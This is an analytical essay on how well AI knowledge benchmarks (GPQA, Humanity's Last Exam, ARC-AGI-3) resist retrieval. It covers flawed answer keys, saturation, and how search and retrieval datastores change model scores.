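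GPT-5 scored nine out of ten for general knowledge but zero for storing new long-term memories. It scored four for recalling what it had learned, with all four points for producing ideas quickly and easily and none for avoiding false statements. Developers often give a model a search tool to reduce such errors. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", meaning the use of a strength to compensate for a weakness. They think search hides both the model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training and its lack of any lasting memory of its own experiences. A web search can find the name of the poison in oleander, but not what a user told the model yesterday.

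Their scoring is less strict about search than one might expect from this argument. Testers must turn off search when testing common sense, and tools when testing arithmetic and short-term memory of text. They turn search on for current affairs, which are worth one point. One sample question is who is president of the United States, and the answer in a model's weights may be out of date. For science, social science and history, which are tested mainly with American school exams, the rules require checks for memorisation but don't mention search.

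The weights do more to limit the effect of retrieval, because general knowledge is worth only ten points. A machine that could look up every fact would still need the other nine abilities. But because the weights are equal, a system that can't retain anything between sessions also loses only ten points, and Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. He thinks many models use external retrieval "to fake persistence". Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90 and still have severe amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

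"Fake" is a strong word for relying on records, which people do all the time. A doctor who keeps notes on patients isn't faking a memory. Whether a test should allow notes depends on what the tester wants to learn, and Hendrycks and colleagues want to know which abilities a mind has without help.

### A test on which stored knowledge should not help

One way to check how much machines depend on stored knowledge is to give them problems whose answers are not stored anywhere. Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, for this purpose. Each puzzle shows an average of about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and no puzzle requires language or schooling.

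For about five years, this worked well. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that language models which answered immediately did badly on the first version, and that real progress came with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer. But the foundation also came to suspect that some of the later progress came from training on similar puzzles. A laboratory can have a model invent millions of them, check its solutions automatically and train it on the successful ones. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had evidently been trained on a good deal of ARC material. While working on one puzzle, it correctly named the colour that ARC uses for each number, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code.

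The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, replacing the puzzles with small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, takes one action at a time and gets no instructions, not even about how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the foundation deliberately made the 110 games in the private sets different from the 25 public ones.

The foundation reported that people could solve every game, while the best AI models scored below 1%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed all its levels on their first attempt, so a typical person would not solve every game.

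The AI scores depend on efficiency as well as on how many levels a model finishes. Its credit for each level is the square of its efficiency relative to a typical successful human player, so a model that takes twice as many actions gets 25%. Later levels count for more. Testers stopped a model when it had taken five times as many actions as the human baseline. A model that finished every level just before that limit would have scored 4%, so a model that scored under 1% failed to finish most of the levels.

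Six months later, the results were completely different. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the model, and Buntz (2026) explains the difference in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. The standard setup is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves OpenAI's hidden record of the model's reasoning from one action to the next. The November scores in the table come from two 2026 posts by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

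| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, best at launch | March 2026 | 0.5% | no score |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | no score |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the gap to the harness, the software around the model. That is correct, but it misleadingly plays down the model's achievement, since GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% without the adapter. The adapter also doesn't seem to give the model any information about the games. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that an earlier setup discarded its models' private reasoning and cut off older parts of the history. People in the foundation's test centre could remember what they were thinking a minute earlier, so the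 adapted setup is arguably fairer for comparing models with them. The standard setup is better for comparing different companies' models.

GPT-6 Astra's play also looks more like learning than retrieval. ARC Prize found that it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

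At the launch, the ARC Prize Foundation had argued that the reasoning of AI models, unlike that of people, is tied to what they know about a subject. The autumn scores count against a strong version of that claim, because the models could have known very little about these games in advance. A sceptic can still say that laboratories may have trained their models on thousands of similar games. The foundation can keep its own games secret, but it can't see everything that went into a model's training. Its score also counts only the actions a player takes during the game, while Chollet's formula would include all the built-in knowledge and training. GPT-6 Astra can work out an unfamiliar game as efficiently as people do, but it may have needed far more experience than any person to learn how.

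*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different doubt, that ARC may measure an aptitude for one kind of puzzle and not general intelligence. If so, the low scores of the spring and the high scores of the autumn both show less about general intelligence than they seem to, though an aptitude for unfamiliar puzzles is still different from retrieval.

It is therefore no longer plausible that the best models do well on tests only because they have stored the answers or can find them, though they may still get many individual answers that way. A model that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game will probably still recall or look up the word "oleandrin", because that is by far the easiest way to answer the question. Its ARC score shows what it can do when there is nothing to look up, but not how it answered the questions on a knowledge test.

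## The view that questions can be written that retrieval does not solve

Many test makers accept that search engines have spoiled questions like the one about oleander, but they think knowledge tests can still work with better questions. They try to write questions that take expertise to answer even with full access to the web. They often call these questions "Google-proof", though "retrieval-resistant" is more accurate, because a test maker can check that a quick web search doesn't find the answer but can't guarantee that no search ever will.

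One example is a practice question for a science test named GPQA, reproduced in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from a company that tests AI models. The question names four proteins that work in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce its energy, and asks which protein has mutations that a father is least likely to pass on to his children. Anyone can find a page about each protein within a minute, but those pages may never mention fathers. The searcher has to know that mitochondria carry a little DNA of their own, that children get this DNA almost entirely from their mother, and that the question therefore depends on which of the four genes is located there. The answer is NADH dehydrogenase 2. A biologist sees immediately that the gene's location matters, but an outsider could read about the proteins for half an hour without knowing to look for it.

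If enough questions work like this, a correct answer is once again evidence of an education, even when the candidate has a phone.

### Testing the questions on people with the web

David Rein and colleagues, most of them at New York University, released GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", in November 2023. They hired people who had or were studying for doctorates in biology, physics or chemistry to write four-option multiple-choice questions.

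A specialist wrote a question and explained its answer, then a second specialist in the same field tried to answer it and suggested changes. The writer revised the question once, and a third specialist tried the new version. Then three non-experts attempted it, each highly educated in one of the other sciences, so a physicist might get a chemistry question. They could use any website but not an AI assistant.

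Question writers earned bonuses when the checking specialists answered correctly and when the non-experts answered incorrectly, so they earned less for questions that were too easy or whose answers other specialists disputed. The non-experts could earn large bonuses for correct answers and spent an average of over 35 minutes on each question. Experts earned nearly $100 an hour, and the dataset cost about $120,000 to produce.

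Across all 546 questions, the specialists answered 65% correctly and the non-experts 34%. When specialists disagreed with a question's writer, they admitted a clear mistake about a quarter of the time after seeing the explanation. Discounting those mistakes raises the specialists' score to 74%. Since a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, the non-experts did about as well as someone who knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest.

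On these figures, a specialist is 1.9 times as likely as an outsider with the web to answer a GPQA question correctly. One correct answer should therefore raise an examiner's estimate that the candidate is a specialist from 50% to 66%, compared with 51% for the oleander question when everyone has a phone. Five correct GPQA answers in a row would raise it to about 96%, if the questions are independent.

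Most people who cite GPQA scores today mean GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified only if both specialists who checked it answered correctly, or if one did and the other had made a demonstrable mistake. No more than one of the three non-experts could have answered it correctly. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from another testing company, gives 65% and 34% as the human scores on this subset, but those are the scores for the full set. The non-experts can't have scored 34% on Diamond, because the selection rule caps their score at one in three. The same rule raised the specialists' score by removing the questions that both of them got wrong.

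Three non-experts are also a small sample. A question passes if at most one of them solves it, so a question that half of all such people could solve would still pass half the time. The answers to some Diamond questions are therefore probably easier to find by searching than "Google-proof" suggests. Even for the rest, the term means only that a few clever outsiders, working in 2023 without AI, failed to find the answer in about half an hour.

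### What happened to GPQA Diamond

The best system that Rein and colleagues tested in 2023, which used GPT-4, scored 39% on GPQA's main set. Vals AI later measured 50% on GPQA Diamond for GPT-4o, 73% for o1 and 86% for GPT-5. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads its list of September 1, 2026 with 95.5%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.2% and Grok 4.6 with 94.7%. Artificial Analysis has since recorded 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

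The test has reached saturation, meaning that top scores are so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates systems. On Vals AI's list, 26 models scored above 90%. The top three are less than one point apart, while a score of 95% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also treats GPQA as saturated. Still, the test lasted unusually long. In a separate discussion, Epoch AI dated its saturation to the winter of 2025, two years after its release, and attributed much of its durability to the expense of having experts try out each other's questions.

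The prompts that Vals AI used contain only the question, its options and sometimes a few worked examples. The models had no web access in these tests but did better than the non-experts, who had it, so searching during the test can't explain the models' higher scores.

A model may still be able to answer from memory a question that people can't answer by searching. The non-experts failed because they hadn't studied the field and couldn't learn enough of it in half an hour. A language model has trained on textbooks and papers from all three fields, so it may already have learned the fact that an outsider couldn't find. It may also have seen some GPQA questions with their answers, which have been public since 2023. The trial shows that the questions separate specialists from outsiders, but not that they separate models that reason from models that recall, since no participant could recall as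 much text as a model can.

A high Diamond score is still strong evidence that a model can answer short questions in these sciences that educated people outside the field get wrong even when they can search the web.

### Questions that models had to fail

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a larger and harder test made by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) described it in *Humanity's Last Exam* as the "final closed-ended academic benchmark". A closed-ended question has one definite answer that a program can check. The version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), has a more modest title and drops the word "final".

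Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the 2,500 public questions. Mathematics makes up 41% of them, and the rest cover more than a hundred subjects. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. About a quarter are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the others need an exact answer. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

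Human reviewers looked at a question only if the leading models of late 2024 had failed to answer it. If it needed an exact answer, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 all had to get it wrong, along with two other OpenAI models if the question was text only. For multiple-choice questions, one model could be right, since it might have been right by chance. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then reduced these to the final set in two rounds. The organisers kept other questions private to check whether later models had merely learned the public ones.

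The rules also required questions to be "non-searchable". To enforce this, the organisers gave the questions to models with a search tool. When such a model answered correctly but a model without search did not, a person checked the question and removed it if the answer was easy to find. According to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, the organisers replaced some of the removed questions from a backup pool. The check depended on early search models such as GPT-4o search and Perplexity's Sonar. If those models failed to find a page with the answer, the question stayed in the test, though a better search agent may find the page easily.

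HLE and GPQA define difficulty differently. For GPQA, Rein and colleagues selected questions that outsiders failed and specialists could answer. The HLE organisers selected questions that models failed, and did not require a second specialist to solve them. This kept HLE scores low at first but let more errors through.

At the launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. These low scores were partly inevitable, according to the *Nature* paper, because the same models were used to choose the questions. DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the selection, is a better guide to how hard the questions are. It scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, so they were hard for other models too.

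Scores without tools then rose quickly. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 21.6% and GPT-5 25.3%. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had scored 40.4% on the text-only questions and Claude Opus 4.6 39.0%, according to *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

In the *Nature* paper, the organisers write that a very high score on HLE would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions and knowledge of current science. They say it would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own or that it is artificial general intelligence, because HLE contains structured academic problems rather than open-ended ones.

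They are less careful in their guidelines, where they say that non-searchable questions ensure that models can't rely on memorisation or simple retrieval. They also welcome questions about precise historical details, trivia and local customs. Someone who knows how many tendons that hummingbird bone supports has almost certainly read the answer or dissected the bird. A quick search may not answer such a question, but a model trained on the right anatomy paper can answer it from memory.

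### Why questions that models fail are often faulty

A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because its official answer is wrong. A filter that keeps only the questions a model fails keeps both kinds.

The effect can be large even if contributors rarely make mistakes. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts to write questions for HLE had a wrong official answer, and that no model gave that wrong answer. All 2,100 would pass the filter and make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that went to reviewers. The real share is harder to calculate because some attempts were new versions of the same question, but the filter would still raise the proportion of wrong answers. Reviewers then had to find the errors, and the rules did not require them to verify an explanation fully if that would take more than five minutes.

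In 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, examined HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It reported that 29% of the official answers, give or take 3.7 points, conflicted directly with peer-reviewed research. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson. No model in the filter had given that answer, which may be because it is a poor answer. Scientists have made only about five atoms of oganesson, chemists expect it to be a solid, and published lists of the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

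The organisers replied with audits of their own. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the whole public set, and with about 18% in a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions. The latter rate rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as wrong, which they say is close to FutureHouse's method. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. They add that some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option, and that others draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily check in published work.

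The first point is persuasive and probably explains much of the difference between the audits. As for experiments, a fact that only one laboratory has observed is very hard to find by search, but if nobody else can confirm it, nobody can tell whether the question is hard or its answer is wrong. FutureHouse found a question like this about snakeflies, whose official answer was that the adults had been seen feeding on nectar. The contributor said that several papers recorded this, but the auditors couldn't find one, so either the question is very hard to answer by retrieval or its official answer is false.

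A larger audit came from Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. Zhai and colleagues had outside experts check all 2,500 questions and, as a further test, had AI models attempt each one eight times. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Many revisions corrected only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, and the uncertain group includes many questions from fields such as engineering and the humanities that the auditors felt unable to judge, so these counts don't show that three quarters of HLE is faulty.

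One can estimate from the scores what share of the questions had faults that mattered. Correcting the questions and official answers raised GPT-5.2's score by 38.0 points on the corrected questions and by 9.95 points on all text-only questions. The corrected questions must therefore be about 26% of the total, and the scores of most other models give nearly the same figure. One can then use that share to calculate how each model did on the questions the auditors left unchanged.

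| Model | Questions left alone (calculated) | Corrected questions, before | Corrected questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 14% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36% | 14% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 31% | 8% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 24% | 8% | 43% |

Once corrected, these questions were no harder for any model than the rest of the test, and for most models they were easier. We would expect this if many of them had passed the original filter only because of their errors. But the comparison has weaknesses. The uncorrected questions include the uncertain ones, some of which are probably faulty too. The auditors also used AI models to suggest corrections, and models are more likely to give an answer that another model helped choose. Human experts made the final decisions, which reduces this problem but doesn't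 remove it.

Some corrections are debatable too. One question was about a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. Test-takers had to say what share of the draft would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The official answer was slightly less than all of it, because the hardware does the two calculations differently, which introduces rounding errors. The auditors changed the answer to exactly all of it, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who had run such a system might well prefer the original.

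Errors in a test can matter less for comparing models than for measuring how much they know. If experts dispute 15% of the answers, the ceiling is roughly 85%, and models far below it can still be compared. The models in Alibaba's test ranked in the same order before and after the corrections, but their uncorrected scores were 8 to 12 points too low. A claim that models in early 2026 could answer only 40% of expert questions was therefore too pessimistic.

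The errors also made models look more overconfident than they were. The *Nature* paper compared models' stated confidence with how often they were right, and found an average error above 70 points for most models. On the questions Zhai and colleagues corrected, GPT-5.2's error fell from 63 to 28. In many of these cases, the model had confidently given the right answer when the official answer was wrong.

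### How long the resistance lasts

Even a flawless retrieval-resistant question is resistant only for a while, most obviously because people publish the answer. HLE's public questions and answers are available to download, and the *Nature* paper lists newer models separately because their developers could have seen the questions and answers. FutureHouse also printed several questions with their official answers to show what was wrong with them, so a search for the oganesson question can now lead straight to the answer.

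Keeping questions private prevents leaks, but questions can also get easier to answer for other reasons. The web grows, and a fact once found only in a thesis may get its own page. Search improves too, and an agent can read far more papers than the handful a person can read in half an hour. Each generation of models learns more of the specialist literature in training, so it needs to search less. Across 60 tests that the major AI developers report, a test's age has strongly influenced whether it becomes saturated, but keeping it private has had little effect. Leaks are therefore unlikely to be the main reason that tests become saturated, and models have also become much better at answering the questions.

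Epoch AI concludes that the old recipe for such tests is obsolete and recommends giving up at least one of its four features: questions in plain text, answers that are easy to grade, tasks that take a person no more than several hours, and experts who do better than machines. At a staff retreat, its researchers laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models to find the step in the manual where each part first appears. In spring 2026, the best models got about 40% right.

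Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems collects mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, and whose solutions a computer can check. Until somebody solves them, these problems resist retrieval better than any exam question can, because there is no answer to find. But they don't test knowledge in the ordinary sense, because they don't sample from a stock of known answers.

### Reasoning and knowledge in HLE-Diamond

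HLE's makers have tried to improve it while keeping the familiar format. Their refined version, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, half of which test mainly reasoning and half mainly knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original with HLE-Diamond when it updated its index of AI capabilities in October 2026.

| Model | Reasoning half | Knowledge half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
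| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |

A single total would show Claude Opus 5.5 leading by four points, but it would hide that the whole lead comes from the knowledge questions, because the two models do equally well on the reasoning questions. The total would also hide that both models do much worse on knowledge than on reasoning, by 20 and 28 points. With 500 questions in each half, chance can't plausibly account for gaps that large.

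This doesn't show that these models reason better than they remember in general, because nobody has matched the two halves for difficulty. An author can make a recall question as hard as they like by choosing an obscure fact, such as one about a little-known bone. Some of the gap may also come from faulty answers, if any survived the revision, because a calculation is easier to verify than a rarely recorded fact. Many questions, including the one about mitochondria, need both reasoning and recall.

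Still, like the results on ARC-AGI-3, the split counts against the idea that high scores come only from stored or retrieved answers. If they did, we would expect the models to do best on the knowledge half, where a stored answer is most useful. The results also show a difficulty for the test makers, because the knowledge questions now separate the two leading models but are also where a good search agent has most to gain. The reasoning questions should be harder to answer by searching, but a question that depends more on reasoning alone measures less of what the test-taker knows.

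## How much retrieval adds to a model's score

Search can raise a model's score only through questions it would otherwise get wrong, so a model that scores higher without search has less to gain, however good the search tool is. Search can also lower a score, because a misleading page may cause the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### A simple model of the gain

The formula below is an illustration and doesn't come from an experiment. It splits a test into questions that a language model can answer from memory and questions that it can't:

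score = *k*(1 − *l*) + (1 − *k*)*fu*

- *k* is the share of questions that the model gets right closed-book.
- *l* is the share of those right answers that it loses because a search misleads it.
- *f* is the chance that search finds a decisive passage for a question the model would otherwise miss.
- *u* is the chance that the model then uses the passage to give the right answer.

Suppose that search never misleads the model, so *l* is zero, and that it finds a decisive passage half the time. If the model uses half of those passages, *fu* is 0.25. A model that knows 20% of the answers then gains 20 points from search and scores 40%, while a model that knows 60% gains 10 points and scores 70%. A model that knows 90% gains only 2.5 points, and even that gain disappears if search makes the model drop 3% of the answers it knew.

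The gain in points is therefore a poor measure of how well search works. A better measure is the gain divided by the share of questions that the model missed closed-book, which could be called the recovery rate. This rate is 25% in all three cases when *l* is zero. Calculated from real scores, it is a net figure, because any correct answers lost through search offset some of those gained. On multiple-choice tests, *k* also includes lucky guesses.

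### Giving a model passages to read

In the simplest experiments, a system finds a few passages for each question and a language model answers with those passages in its prompt. The model can't search again or open other pages. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this with a very large datastore called CompactDS.

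They collected 639 million documents, including web pages, textbooks, scientific papers and forum posts, and cut them into 1.9 billion passages of 256 words. A small neural network called an encoder turned each passage into a list of 768 numbers, so that passages about similar things got similar lists. The encoder also turns each question into a list. The system multiplies each number in the question's list by the number in the same position in a passage's list and adds up the results. A high total suggests that the passage is relevant.

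If each text were represented by only two numbers, a question about the poison in oleander might become (0.8, 0.6), a passage about plant poisons (0.9, 0.4), and a passage about pruning shrubs (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying each of the question's numbers by the matching number in a passage and adding the results gives 0.96 for the poisons passage and 0.62 for the pruning passage, so the system ranks the poisons passage higher.

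Holding all the full lists in memory would take more than five terabytes, so the system first searches compressed copies, looking only in the groups of passages closest to the question. This search is fast but inexact, so the system then rescores up to 1,000 candidates using uncompressed lists from a larger encoder, which are stored on disk. The best three or ten passages go into the prompt before the question, with the most relevant one last. The lookup takes less than a second.

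An earlier datastore of the same kind, MassiveDS, held 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Shao, He and colleagues (2024) used it with Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*. The table compares their results with those of Lyu and colleagues, who used the newer Llama 3.1 8B. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, and Natural Questions consists of queries people typed into Google. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and MMLU Pro is a harder version with ten options per question. MATH contains problems from mathematics competitions.

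| Test | Datastore | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Recovery rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | MassiveDS | 64.1% | 77.0% | 36% |
| Natural Questions | MassiveDS | 26.6% | 34.6% | 11% |
| MMLU | MassiveDS | 45.8% | 49.3% | 6% |
| MMLU | CompactDS | 68.9% | 75.3% | 21% |
| MMLU Pro | CompactDS | 39.8% | 53.1% | 22% |
| MATH | CompactDS | 46.9% | 55.9% | 17% |
| GPQA | CompactDS | 29.9% | 32.4% | 4% |

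In 2024, retrieval seemed to help with trivia and not much else. With MassiveDS, Llama 2 7B beat a model almost twice its size on both sets of factual questions, but not on MMLU. Shao and colleagues suggested that MMLU needs more reasoning and that their datastore lacked the right textbooks. They also found that some weaker models did well on trivia but stayed near chance on MMLU whatever passages they received. In terms of the formula, these models' *u* was close to zero on MMLU, probably because applying what a passage explains is much harder than copying a name out of it.

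The CompactDS results changed this picture, but the gains are smaller than the headline figures make them look. Lyu and colleagues report relative gains of 10% on MMLU, 33% on MMLU Pro, 19% on MATH and 14% on GPQA. In percentage points, the gains are 6.4, 13.3, 9.0 and 2.5. The GPQA gain is only about 8% of the original score, rather than the reported 14%.

Part of the improvement since 2024 came from the model that read the passages. When Lyu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B passages from MassiveDS, its average score across MMLU's four subject groups rose by about 4.6 points; with their own datastore, it rose by 6.3. Better sources also helped. A collection of educational text alone raised the MMLU Pro score by 7.6 points, compared with 2.1 for the version of Wikipedia used in many earlier experiments. Mathematical web pages alone raised the MATH score from 46.9% to 52.7%, probably because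 they contained methods and worked examples that applied to the problems.

Results are less consistent on GPQA, whose writers tried to make its questions hard to answer by retrieval. Llama 3.1 8B barely beat guessing with or without the passages. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, did worse with CompactDS in all three sciences, by 2.2 points in physics, 5.1 in biology and 5.4 in chemistry. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the larger model's better reasoning left less for retrieval to add. That could explain a small gain, but a loss, if real, means that the passages led the model to get more questions wrong than they helped it get right. However, QwQ 32B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, rose from 58.1% to 63.1% on GPQA Diamond, a gain of only about ten of the 198 questions. Simple retrieval seems to help a little at best on GPQA.

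The system often found useful passages but did not rank them near the top. To measure this, Lyu and colleagues took 100 candidates for each question and picked the three that most increased the model's probability of giving the correct answer. With these passages, the small model scored 63.1% on MMLU Pro, compared with 57.8% for the 70B model without retrieval. This method can't be used in practice because it requires the answer key. It may also favour passages that push the model toward the right option by luck, so the best score that better ranking could achieve is probably lower. Still, the result suggests that better ranking would add several points without any new text.

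### Retrieving text the model has already seen

In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested how much retrieval adds when a model has already trained on the same text. They trained five models of different sizes and let each one retrieve passages from its own training data. They then fitted a curve to the models' scores without retrieval and used it to estimate how much more training compute a model would need to match its score with retrieval.

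| Model size (parameters) | MMLU without retrieval | MMLU with retrieval | Recovery rate (calculated) | Equivalent increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 23% | 5.3 times |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 23% | 7.2 times |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 23% | 4.7 times |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 23% | 4.2 times |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 23% | 2.9 times |

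On average, retrieval raised scores as much as multiplying the training compute by 4.9. Removing documents that overlapped with the test questions made little difference. Clearly, a model can't recall or use much of the text it was trained on without seeing it again.

Retrieval corrected almost exactly the same share of errors in the largest model as in the smallest, although the largest used 130 times as much training compute. The gain still fell from 11.9 points to 5.5, as the simple formula predicts when *k* rises and *fu* stays the same. The increase in training compute that would produce the same gain also fell, because over this range the returns to extra training diminished more slowly than the returns to retrieval. If the 23% recovery rate held for a model that scored 90% closed-book, retrieval would add 2.3 points.

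The recovery rate varies widely between tests. On SimpleQA, a test of short and mostly obscure factual questions, Fang and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 8B from 1.5% to 74.0%, a recovery rate of 74%. On GPQA, the same model with the same retrieval system rose only from 30.6% to 34.8%. More than 70% of the SimpleQA answers are in Wikipedia, but many are in tables and information boxes that the standard downloads often leave out, so a mediocre open-book score can be due to missing text. With one standard copy of Wikipedia, the model scored 55.4% on SimpleQA. With a copy that Fang and colleagues had extracted more carefully, it scored 69.0%, and when they added the other pages that the test makers had cited, it scored 85.2%.

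Fang and colleagues found that retrieval was equivalent to more additional training in science, engineering and mathematics than in the humanities. The ten MMLU subjects with the largest gains included medical genetics and world religions, where one would expect facts to matter, but also philosophy and college physics. Fang and colleagues suggest that reading extra text may give a model more opportunity to process the question, as well as more facts. A simpler possibility is that a physics textbook states the formula or method that a question needs. In either case, the model still has to work out the answer, so a gain from retrieval doesn't show that a question tests only memory.

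Fang and colleagues also found that retrieval raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on a set of 500 MATH problems, from 48.7% to 56.8% with one attempt per question. Without retrieval, having the model attempt each question several times and taking its most common answer raised the score to 55.9%. Doing both raised it to 64.3%. The combined gain is about the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the two methods mostly corrected different errors.

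### A memory that the model does not read

Retrieval helps less when the model can't read what the system finds. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, studied a method that retrieves single words. Before the model writes each word, the system compares the model's internal state with hundreds of millions of states that it recorded while the model read other texts. It finds the closest 1,600 or 2,048 and checks which word came next in each. Then it mixes the two predictions:

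probability of a word = *λ* × (probability from the stored neighbours) + (1 − *λ*) × (probability from the model)

The weight *λ* was between 0.1 and 0.3. If *λ* is 0.2 and the word "Ouse" has a probability of 50% from the neighbours and 10% from the model, its combined probability is 18%.

This memory made the models better at predicting ordinary text. It also helped slightly with tasks such as judging whether a customer review is positive. In one such test, Llama 2 7B's score rose from 74.6% to 77.0%. But on arithmetic word problems, the same model's score fell from 14.8% to 12.1%, or to 13.5% when the stored text came from mathematics textbooks. Geng and colleagues conclude that the method helps with memory but not reasoning.

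The second half of that conclusion has better support than the first. The "memory-intensive" tasks mostly involve sorting texts into categories, and many of the gains were under a point. On Natural Questions, which does test factual recall, the memory raised or lowered the three models' scores by less than a point when it used text from Wikipedia and similar sources.

Geng and colleagues then made sure that the correct answer was always among the neighbours, but Llama 3 8B's score on Natural Questions rose from 23.6% to only 46.4%. This amounts to setting *f* to 1 in the simple formula, which makes *u* about 0.3. A question from another test asked for an actor who starred in *Stargate SG-1* and also appeared in *Twin Peaks*. Wikipedia has both facts, in different paragraphs, but the system retrieved only actors from *Stargate SG-1*. A model that can read both paragraphs has at least a chance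 to combine the facts.

### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

A search agent can do more than any of these systems because it can read one page and then decide what to look for next. Developers often report scores with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test whose expert questions were included only if models failed them. The difference between the two scores gives a rough idea of what search adds. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them. R&D World compiled scores for newer models from the developers' documents.

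| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Recovery rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |

Grok 4 gained 13.2 points, which is also a recovery rate of 18%. As closed-book scores more than doubled, the gain from tools fell by more than half, but much of that fall was because the newer models missed fewer questions. In the last two rows, Mythos 5 knew or worked out slightly more than Mythos Preview without tools, but its score with tools was no higher, so the extra closed-book answers were probably ones that tools could already supply.

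These recovery rates are low partly because the organisers removed questions that early search models could answer easily. Faulty official answers also lower the rates. If these faults limit the highest possible score to roughly 85%, Mythos 5 could gain only about 26 points over its score without tools, and it gained a fifth of those with tools.

"Tools" also covers more than search. When Anthropic gave the exam by Phan and colleagues to Mythos Preview with tools, the model could search the web, open pages and run programs. It could also work through up to three million tokens per question, because the system periodically compressed its earlier work. Since much of the exam is mathematics, some of the gain may come from calculation or longer work, and nobody can tell from the two totals how much came from retrieval.

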